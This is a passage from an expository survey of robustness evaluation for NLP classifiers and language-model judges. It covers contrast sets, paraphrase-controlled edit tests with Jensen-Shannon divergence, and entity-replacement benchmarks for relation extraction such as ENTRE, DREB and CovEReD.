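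The definition starts from a test example *x* and a measure of distance *d* between texts. All texts close to *x*, each with its correct label, form the local decision boundary:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}.

A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this collection, usually one in which *y*′ differs from the label of *x*. A model *f* passes if *f*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every member. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. In practice, the experts judge which variants are close enough instead of computing *d*. This avoids the problem that no simple distance measure tracks meaning.

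The editors work without seeing any model's answers. If they kept only the edits that fooled one model, the set would reflect that model's weaknesses and be less useful for testing others. Gardner and colleagues allow a preliminary test of a model on a few edits, to learn which phenomena are worth the effort, but keep it separate from the real editing.

This is nearly the opposite of how researchers make adversarial examples. They search for a change that alters a given model's output although the correct answer stays the same, so they find over-reaction in that model. A contrast set consists mainly of label-changing edits that anyone can reuse, and it mostly exposes under-reaction. Three of the ten datasets show how much the results varied (all figures are percentages):

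| Task | Model | Original examples | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Order of two events in a news story | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Attachment of a phrase in a sentence | Parser using ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

For the first task, three experts wrote new revisions of the 488 test reviews that the crowd workers had already reversed. Human readers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder for people to judge.

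The second task is a form of relation extraction, in which the relation between two events is "before" or "after". In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the events, while moving the "once" clause to the front does not. The system was right on 60.0% of the edits that changed a conjunction and on 66.5% of those that changed the order in which the text mentions the events.

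Consistency was lowest in grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that always chose the same word would get exactly one sentence of each pair right. The parser tested was 64.7% accurate on one version of the sentences and 46.0% on the other, so it had to get both right in at least 10.7% of pairs. It did so in 17.3%, not far above that minimum. The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where such phrases are too rare for the weakness to show.

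### Why passing is not proof

An error on a contrast set shows that the model has a fault near the original example, but a perfect score doesn't show that it has none there. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Each of their sets contains one to five edited examples, but a sentence has far more slight variations than anyone could label.

A classifier can also get the right answers through a second shortcut, counting pleasant and unpleasant words. One expert edit changes a viewer who felt "quite sick" by the end of a film into one who felt "quite happy", and a classifier that only counts such words gets both versions right. It would fail only on an edit that used words of praise to express contempt. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper bound on how often the model is right throughout the neighbourhood of a test example.

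### Finding the cue to edit

Label-changing edits show that a classifier ignores something important, but they often don't show what it relies on instead. Researchers must suspect a particular cue before they can test it. Counting words, as researchers did with SNLI, suggests single words as cues but misses patterns such as the relative length of two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava used a system called UNMASK on MNLI, which can find such patterns because a language model proposes them.

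The language model receives batches of training examples without their labels. It describes surface patterns that recur in them and writes each as a line of Python code that returns "true" or "false" for any example. One rule returns "true" if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. For MNLI, a sample of 5,000 examples yielded 625 proposed rules. After the system repaired faulty code and merged duplicates, 172 were left.

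Because the rules are code, a program can apply them to every example and count the labels. A rule passes if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, after a statistical correction for the large number of rules tried. The system kept the ten best rules for MNLI. It then examined examples that contain a cue but don't have the label associated with it, such as long hypotheses that aren't neutral. A classifier that relies on length will predict "neutral" too often on these examples.

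The last step is GPT-4o's edit to remove the cue. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the two sentences still stand in the same relation. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the classifier's probability for the label *y* that the cue suggests, the effect of the edit is

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | *e*(*x*)) − *p*(*y* | *x*).

The classifier counts as using the cue if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

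Word overlap between premise and hypothesis had the largest effect on BERT. When they shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15 points. Removing the length cue lowered the probability of "neutral" by 11 points, and removing negation words lowered that of "contradiction" by 8. Three of the patterns that moved BERT towards "contradiction", all involving words like "no" or "never", had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, so two models can learn different shortcuts from the same dataset.

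A cue may also fail the test because it is rare. The test did not confirm that either model used the pairing of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", which occurs in about 1% of contradictions. Removing the pairing still lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words, so the negative result may be due to too few examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the system to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten surviving rules matched names of religious, racial or sexual groups, although the system was given no information about which groups the comments mentioned. BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues, and removing them cut BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points.

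As on MNLI, those figures are upper limits, since an edit that removed the name of a group could also remove the insult aimed at it. When the edits removed one cue and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed the test on BERT. The largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words often make a comment toxic, so it is doubtful that this cue is spurious.

The verified rules can also help correct the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the comments into groups, balanced the groups, and retrained BERT's final layer. Its lowest accuracy on any combination of label and demographic group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier project had reached 70.1% with group labels assigned by hand. The method can find only cues that can be written as a rule about the text, so it misses shortcuts based on tone or topic.

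### Current language models as classifiers

Current language models can classify a text from an instruction, without training on the dataset. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used Kaushik and colleagues' reviews to test four models suited to labelling text in bulk: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, was between 91.7% and 94.8%. The reviews have been public for years, so the models' training data may include some of them.

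DeepSeek Flash was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the revisions, and it got both right in 87.7% of pairs. If its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, so it doesn't share the parser's tendency to get one sentence right and the other wrong.

The remaining errors are concentrated in unfavourable reviews that an editor had made favourable. The models' accuracy on these was between 78% and 90%, compared with 94% to 98% on other reviews. All four models misclassified the same 170 texts, 83 of which were edits of this kind. In their explanations, the models cited leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some editors may have reversed only part of the verdict, in which case the test now measures the quality of its labels as well as the models' performance.

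A classifier can do well on label-changing edits and still over-react. Wang and Song also used HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors that fills 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups. All four models had balanced accuracy above 95% on the full suite, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

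Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced its gap between groups only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4 Preview changed its classification depending on the group in 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with fewer than 1% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

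In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built a contrast set of 163 sentence pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In many pairs, the same slur appears once as abuse of a woman and once in a sentence that condemns its use. A frontier language model got both sentences right in every pair, while the best of five simple classifiers did so in 71% of pairs. But a program generated the sentences from 40 templates, and Yadav and Bhardwaj present the set as a check of particular skills that can't estimate performance on real comments.

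### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models. Such a judge is a classifier whose label is a verdict, so editing the answer can test it in the same way. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians.

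For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs, and the judge then graded each response separately. The verdict flipped as intended in 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. The paper's text reports that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6%, but its own counts (219 of 493 pairs) give 44.4%, and only that figure brings the total to 100%. By the same counts, the judge passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it.

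This is weak performance, but the judge isn't the only possible cause. The two responses weren't minimal edits of one text, and Mistral-7B may have missed the criterion in ways that the inspection didn't catch. The models also ran at a setting that lets their answers vary between runs, so some verdicts may have flipped by chance. Separating this noise from a real response requires a control, such as a comparison with reworded answers.

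In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. In most of the other cases, the verdict was that the response met neither the criterion nor its opposite. A general tendency to reject responses would produce this pattern.

Evidence from a wider range of judges also points to under-reaction. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, in four subject areas. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more forceful, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves".

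The researchers asked each judge for a graded score, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the edits that should make no difference. Verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of these harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The second figure depends partly on the cut-off, because a strict stability requirement makes missed changes more likely. All seven judges responded more often to a wider scope than to more forceful wording, by an average of 12 percentage points.

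## Scoring the response and controlling for rewording

The simplest score for an edit test is the flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label changes after the edit:

flip rate = (number of texts with *f*(*e*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / (number of texts).

The rate at which predictions change is easy to compute because it doesn't require correct labels. It should be zero after label-preserving edits and high after label-changing ones, but a high rate can mislead because it ignores whether the predictions were right. The medical judge in the HealthBench experiment changed its verdict in about 56% of pairs, and almost a third of those changes were in the wrong direction.

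Pairwise consistency takes the correct labels into account. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, introduced it as accuracy on edited examples, counted only where the model got the original right:

pairwise consistency = P(*f*(*e*(*x*)) = *y*′ | *f*(*x*) = *y*).

One study tested models that answer a question from a passage. One original question was "Who captains Richmond Football Club?" An edit could change the entity, by replacing the club with its reserve team, or the relation, by asking who wears number 9 for the club. A model that answered 71% of ordinary test questions correctly had a pairwise consistency of 65% on entity edits and 53% on relation edits.

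### What the two scores hide

Accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the edits don't determine pairwise consistency. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and a model gets 80 originals and 70 edited texts right. It can get both right in at most 70 pairs. It must get both right in at least 50, because only 20 originals are wrong and so at most 20 of the 70 correct edits can be paired with a wrong original. Pairwise consistency can therefore range from 50/80 (62.5%) to 70/80 (87.5%). The table shows both extremes and the intermediate case where the two kinds of error are independent. The flip rates assume a task with two labels.

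| Both right | Only original right | Only edit right | Neither right | Pairwise consistency | Flip rate if edits change the label | Flip rate if edits preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 70.0% | 62% | 38% |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 87.5% | 90% | 10% |

When an edit changes the label, the prediction flips if the model gets the original and edited texts both right or both wrong. In the last row, 20 of the 90 flips are between two wrong answers.

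Pairwise consistency ignores every pair whose original the model got wrong, so two models' scores can be based on different examples. A model that gets 40 of 100 originals right, and 36 of those 40 edited versions, scores 90%, higher than any model in the table. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) divides by the total number of pairs, which is contrast consistency for sets of two. The same model would then score 36% and rank below every model in the table.

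Neither score shows why an answer changed. In *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024) measured a pairwise consistency of 68.6% after replacing the names in documents. But a model can also fail on a new text because it is sensitive to wording in general.

### Every edit also changes the wording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues make this sensitivity their central objection to edit tests. Every edit changes the wording as well as the chosen factor, so a change in the output may be due to the wording alone.

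One study used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. Swapping the gendered words changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (*p* = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038), but at 1.4 percentage points it is much smaller than the raw flip rate of 7.4%.

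Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their responses can vary even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases without changing anything. Its decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Always choosing the most probable word removed the differences in three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, but decisions from a model hosted by an outside company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons.

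### Paraphrases as a control

Yang and colleagues use paraphrases much as a drug trial uses a placebo. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each text, measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit changes.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all miss, use the closest one that doesn't change too much.
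3. Give the tested model the original, the edited text and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each possible answer.
4. Calculate how far the edit moved these probabilities from the original, and how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Test whether the edit moved them further on average.

In one text, a 28-year-old woman reports that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the control paraphrase also changes one, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense". The two edits need to match in size because heavier rewording has a larger effect, and a light edit would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

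The distance in the fourth step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the model's probabilities for the original, *Q* those for the changed text, and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 their average. Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log [*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)], summed over the possible answers *k*. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. With natural logarithms the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, as *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) notes.

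If *R* stands for the probabilities after the paraphrase, each text gives one difference:

Δ = JSD(*P*, *Q*) − JSD(*P*, *R*).

A paired *t*-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain. Comparing the edit and the paraphrase on the same text matters because on some questions the model barely favors one answer over another, so almost any change moves the answer.

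### Effects too small to flip an answer

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so the edit doesn't count as a flip, but the divergence is 0.021. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does count as a flip, although its divergence is only 0.0003. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how close the model was to the threshold before the edit.

In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of how models allocate medical resources between two people, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average shift in probability for the attribute "caregiver" was the largest of any combination of model and attribute tested. But its flip rate was only 19%, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini, because its probabilities often started so far below one half that even a large shift left them below it.

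Random variation hides small effects too. Let a model choose an action with probability *p*₀ for the original and *p*₁ for the edited text. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

½ [2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Half the term in square brackets is the model's average self-disagreement, the rate at which two runs on the same prompt give different answers. The edit adds only the square of the change in probability, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds one point to the flip rate. If researchers measure self-disagreement on the originals alone, a real effect can appear negative. For example, when an edit raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected flip rate is 26%, but repeated runs of the original disagree 32% of the time.

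Yang and colleagues compared the measures in simulations, adding artificial effects of known size to a model's real outputs. On one of the medical questions, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms.

### One effect that disappeared and one that remained

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues applied their control to 100 of the dataset's patient texts and four of its edits, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases, or added exclamations and words like "really". Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The four edits,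 two models, three questions and five measures made 120 tests.

Only five results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. All five involved the exclamatory style and the smaller model, and neither gender edit had an effect distinguishable from paraphrasing. Even these five need some caution, because the exclamatory edits rewrote so much text that some paraphrases couldn't change as much, which makes an effect easier to find. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

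Repeating the original prompt would have been too weak a control. Compared with such repeats, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference between their results.

The reanalysis didn't include clinicians, so it doesn't directly test the claim that models are more sensitive than clinicians. Gourabathina and colleagues based that claim on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited text, and they treated a higher value as a sign of stability. But a model that says "yes" to everything is perfectly stable and has a mutual information of zero. The smaller Llama model recommended further resources for 99% of the original texts, which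 limits its mutual information to about 0.08 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for evenly divided answers. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that their models gave the same answer to some questions for nearly every text, so part of the gap between models and clinicians may come from the measure.

The control did confirm a gender effect in a test of occupations. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. They coded each swap as *d* = +1 if it made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, then fitted

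Δ*y* = β*d* + error,

where Δ*y* is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and the paraphrase. For the larger model β was about −0.5, so making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the models were usually far too confident for such a shift to matter. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's extra flips were no longer significant, while the divergence and β still were.

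### What the control can miss

A paraphrase may change the meaning. In a medical text, a slightly different word can alter the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and the model may be right to respond. The baseline then includes real effects of meaning, so an edit needs a larger effect to be distinguished from it. With only 100 patient texts, the tests could also miss modest effects. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a negative result as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrasing, not as proof that the edited factor has no effect.

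The divergence also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it means little for long answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* found that tests with fixed answer choices missed failures that appeared only in open-ended tests. One alternative is to sample many answers, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, drawing 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". For their evaluation data, the researchers used language models to filter out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted with trivial rewording.

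A comparison of sizes also ignores direction. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, and found that describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. The divergence was not significantly larger than for paraphrases. But if paraphrases raise and lower the log-odds at random while the change of race mostly raises them, the two can have the same average size and different consequences. A signed test can detect this difference. Suppose a swap and a paraphrase each flip 20 answers, and 18 of the swap's flips go from "no" to "yes". If the swap had no effect, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000.

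### Applying the control to label-changing edits

A model should respond more strongly to a label-changing edit than to a paraphrase. If it doesn't, that suggests it is under-reacting. Yang and colleagues used such an edit to check that their method could detect a strong effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

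The answer also has to move to the right label, which a large divergence doesn't guarantee. A more suitable score uses the probability of the new correct label *y*′. If *r*(*x*) is the paraphrase, the score is

*p*(*y*′ | *e*(*x*)) − *p*(*y*′ | *r*(*x*)).

For "Facebook acquired Instagram in 2012", the edit might replace "acquired" with "sued" and the paraphrase might use "purchased". The score is the probability of the relation "sued" after the edit minus its probability after the paraphrase. *CROP* (2026) builds suitable sets for mathematics problems, each with an original, a paraphrase and a version with one condition changed. A language model writes them, and a separate pass checks them.

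### Scoring the edits themselves

Researchers usually score edits on validity (whether the label changes as intended), minimality (how little else changes) and fluency (whether the text reads naturally). *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) measures validity by how often the edits flip a classifier's label, and minimality by the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. It measures fluency by GPT-2's perplexity, which is lower when the model can predict the text more easily.

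Changing a classifier's prediction conflicts with keeping the edit small. When Qwen3-32B edited news articles to change their topic, a plain request for a minimal edit flipped 16% of a BERT classifier's predictions, and the edited articles had a similarity of 0.86 to the originals. Repeated revision with feedback flipped 97.5% but lowered the similarity to 0.47. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models edit texts to reverse the models' own predictions. When asked to name the decisive evidence before editing, models made smaller edits, and more of these were in passages that people had marked as evidence, but the edits reversed the prediction less often.

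Keeping only the edits that flip a classifier's prediction is reasonable when the edits are meant to explain that classifier. It is a bad way to choose edits for testing the classifier, because it discards every case where the prediction should have changed but didn't. A test needs edits whose correct labels people have checked.

Fluent examples still need that check. Paranjape and colleagues judged 96% of a sample of their generated questions fluent, but about 30% of the generated examples had a wrong answer or a question that the passage couldn't answer. Automatic filtering reduced this only to about 25%, so they removed bad examples by hand until they had 1,000 pairs for each kind of edit. Modarressi and colleagues checked 50 relations in their edited documents and found 45 plausible.

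In a task with two labels, if a share *q* of the edited texts have the wrong label, a model whose true accuracy is *a* will on average score

(1 − *q*)*a* + *q*(1 − *a*).

With 10% wrong labels, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. Bad edits also distort flip rates. If an edit meant to preserve the label changes it, a correct response counts as over-reaction.

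## Relation extractors when the entity names change

Entity replacement swaps an entity's name for another but keeps the stated relation the same. Researchers use it to detect entity bias, which means predicting from the names in a text instead of from what the text says about them. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model as having this bias if its prediction changes solely because the sentence mentions a different entity, provided the sentence contains enough evidence to determine the answer without the name. That condition excludes cases like the TACRED sentence about Laura Silsby, where nobody could work out her religion without the word "Baptist".

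### Giving the model only the names

In a simpler test, researchers give the model only the two names and ask it for the relation, as Peng and colleagues did with BERT. This test doesn't require edited sentences.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, ran a similar test on LUKE, a language model trained to represent entities as well as words. When they masked everything except the entity names in each TACRED test sentence, LUKE still gave the correct relation for more than 70% of the sentences. This figure may overstate how well the names alone predict the relation because, unlike F1, it counts correct "no relation" answers. Most TACRED sentences have that label, and it is a good guess for any two names with no obvious connection.

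Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, without training it on the task. They gave the model a relation's name and description, one example sentence and a pair of names, and asked whether the relation held between the two. On a version of TACRED, F1 was 10.6% with the names alone and 22.0% with the sentence. On FewRel, another relation dataset, the scores were 25.0% and 32.4%.

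The model scored 50.7% on a third dataset, drawn from the New York Times, when given only the entity names. Many of the examples concern famous people and places, such as a celebrity's birthplace, so the model could answer from what it had learned in training. Chakma and colleagues left this dataset out of their main experiments for that reason.

To measure how much a model relies on entity names when it has the full text, researchers have to keep the sentence and change the names. Names-only scores don't measure this reliance, just as hypothesis-only scores in natural language inference don't measure how much a model relies on cues in the hypothesis when it also has the premise.

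### TACRED's repeated names

TACRED's test set has 15,509 sentences but only 420 different subject names, an average of 37 sentences per name. "ShopperTrak" alone is the subject of 270 sentences. If a model associates that name with a particular relation, the association can affect 270 answers. A high score on TACRED is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle names it has not seen before.

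Wang and colleagues also found incorrect entity annotations in more than 10% of the test sentences, such as Bank of America marked as a person and "his" marked as an organisation. Replacing such entities with others of the same labelled type would produce nonsense. The researchers therefore ran a separate name recogniser, inspected the cases where it disagreed with the annotations, and removed the faulty sentences, which left 12,419.

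### Searching for names that fool the model

Their replacement procedure, ENTRE, changes only the names of people and organisations, since at least one of the two entities in every TACRED example belongs to these types. The new names come from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. ENTRE repeats two steps:

1. Run the model and collect the sentences for which it gives the correct relation.
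2. Replace the names in those sentences with random names of the same type, then return to step 1.

The loop runs up to 200 times. LUKE's F1 score fell from 72.7% to 45.0%, a relative drop of 38%, although the paper prints 44%. The score of IRE, an extractor that also receives each entity's type, fell from 74.6% to 49.3%.

One of the sentences reports that a government minister signed a loan agreement with the ADF. It states no relation between the two marked entities, and LUKE originally predicted none. When the names were replaced with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", LUKE predicted "members", as it did when given only the two new names. This is a clear case of entity bias, but one new name also sounds like a local branch of the other, a connection the original names didn't suggest.

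A random draw would rarely produce such a pair, but ENTRE makes many draws and stops changing a sentence once the model gets it wrong. Suppose a random replacement misleads the model about a sentence with probability *p*. The chance that the model is still right after *k* replacements is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose each replacement name has a probability *p* of misleading the model. If *p* is 1%, the model survives 200 replacements only 13% of the time. Even if *p* is 0.1%, it eventually fails on 18% of such sentences. The scores after ENTRE therefore measure a worst case, in which a long search is made for misleading names, and they greatly understate the model's accuracy on a typical new name. If the model stays correct on a sentence through all 200 replacements, that is good evidence that it relies on the text there.

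### What happens when the names are hidden

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of both extractors that received different information about the two entities. The table gives their F1 scores in percent.

| Information about the entities | LUKE, original names | LUKE, after ENTRE | IRE, original names | IRE, after ENTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 72.7 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Name and type | 72.3 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
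| Type only | 44.9 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Neither | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

Changing the names can't affect models that don't receive them, so their scores barely change. This also shows that removing the faulty sentences didn't cause the large drops in the other rows. With the names hidden, IRE scores 12 points higher than the standard model after ENTRE but almost 14 points lower on the original sentences. Giving LUKE the entity types as well as the names cut its loss from 28 points to 11. IRE receives the types by default and still lost 25 points, so types don't reliably prevent large losses.

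Hiding names helps less when the test is less severe. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) also takes replacement names of the same type from Wikipedia, using only names absent from the training set, but it describes no repeated search for failures. On TACRED, the F1 score fell from 71.1% to 63.8% for the large version of LUKE and from 70.8% to 61.5% for RoBERTa. With the names masked, the two models scored 61.7% and 60.6% on the edited sentences, slightly worse than the standard models. These falls are much smaller than those on ENTRE, which suggests that ENTRE's search for failures accounts for a large part of the falls it reports.

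Mensah and colleagues ran the same test on financial and biomedical texts. On the financial dataset, LUKE lost 1.6 points and RoBERTa lost 2.4. On the biomedical dataset, RoBERTa lost 9.8 points, and the version with masked names lost 9.5. Masking should have hidden the new names, so most of the biomedical loss probably has some other cause, such as changes to names that the mask didn't cover. A fall in accuracy after entity replacement is therefore weak evidence of entity bias unless a model without access to the names loses less.

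### Filtering the replacement names

A random name of the right type can still fit its sentence poorly, for example if a sports club replaces a bank in a sentence about withdrawing money. He et al. made this criticism of ENTRE in January 2025, when they presented a new test, DREB. They also criticised an earlier test that kept only the sentences whose relation a model couldn't guess from the names. That selection greatly reduced the share of "no relation" sentences, so an extractor could raise its score by reporting relations more readily. DREB keeps the original mix of labels.

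The researchers built it by replacing entities with others of the same type from Wikidata, a public database of facts about named things, and putting the results through two filters. One filter is a classifier trained to predict the relation from the names alone, such as "Steve Jobs" and "Apple" in "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage". The researchers used it to choose replacement names that reveal as little as possible about the relation.

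The other filter checks how natural the sentence sounds. For a sentence *W* of *n* words, GPT-2 computes the perplexity

log PPL(*W*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁),

where *P* is the probability of each word given the words before it. The researchers kept the candidate with the lowest perplexity. In a plot of numerical representations of the sentences, the edited sentences largely overlapped with the originals when they used this filter, and drifted away from them when they didn't. Neither filter checks that a sentence still states the same relation.

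He et al. tested standard LUKE and IRE models on DREB versions of TACRED and two revisions of it. TACREV corrects labels in TACRED's validation and test sets, and Re-TACRED also redefines the relations. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Dataset | LUKE, original | LUKE, DREB | IRE, original | IRE, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 70.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| TACREV | 80.2 | 50.6 | 79.4 | 57.2 |
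| Re-TACRED | 88.9 | 39.4 | 87.4 | 46.3 |

LUKE's score on TACRED drops nearly as much with DREB as with ENTRE, even though DREB doesn't search for names that make the model under test fail. DREB's names still aren't a random sample, because the names-only filter rejects names that would help a model, and some of those it keeps may point towards a wrong relation. The results show how extractors perform when the names give them little or no help, which is a harder test than using average new names.

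Scores fall most on Re-TACRED, where the models originally did best, so errors in TACRED's labels are not the main cause. Most of the edited sentences are still answerable, since LUKE scored 77.7% on this version of DREB after He and colleagues trained the model with MixDebias, a method for reducing entity bias.

### Changing the names throughout a document

An entity can occur many times in a document, under several names, and take part in several relations. Changing the name in only one sentence would break its connection to the other mentions. Modarressi and colleagues therefore designed CovEReD, which replaces every mention of an entity, and applied it to Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles with labelled triples.

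CovEReD first merges entities that share a name. It then looks for a replacement among the entities in the rest of the collection. A candidate has to meet these conditions:

- It has the same type as the original entity and comes from a different document.
- It has occurred in the same position of the same relation at least once. "United States", for example, can be the second entity in the relation "country".
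- The text around it, up to 16 words on each side, resembles the text around the original.
- Its name is neither too similar to the original name nor too different from it. The upper limit prevents "U.S." from replacing "United States".

These conditions are meant to prevent absurd sentences such as "Obama was born in Panthera leo", which gives an animal species as a birthplace. CovEReD ranks the remaining candidates, picks one of the top three at random, and moves on to the next entity. It keeps the finished document only if at least 70% of the triples have a new name for at least one entity.

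One article describes *The Eminem Show*, an album by the rapper Eminem, and lists its singles. In the edited version, the album is *London Calling*, the rapper is Marilyn Manson, and "The Ultimate Collection" replaces the single "Cleanin' Out My Closet". A model trained on unedited articles extracted the triple (Cleanin' Out My Closet, part of, The Eminem Show) from the original but missed (The Ultimate Collection, part of, London Calling) in the edited version, which states the relation in the same words. However, the model may have missed it because "The Ultimate Collection" sounds more like an album than a song.

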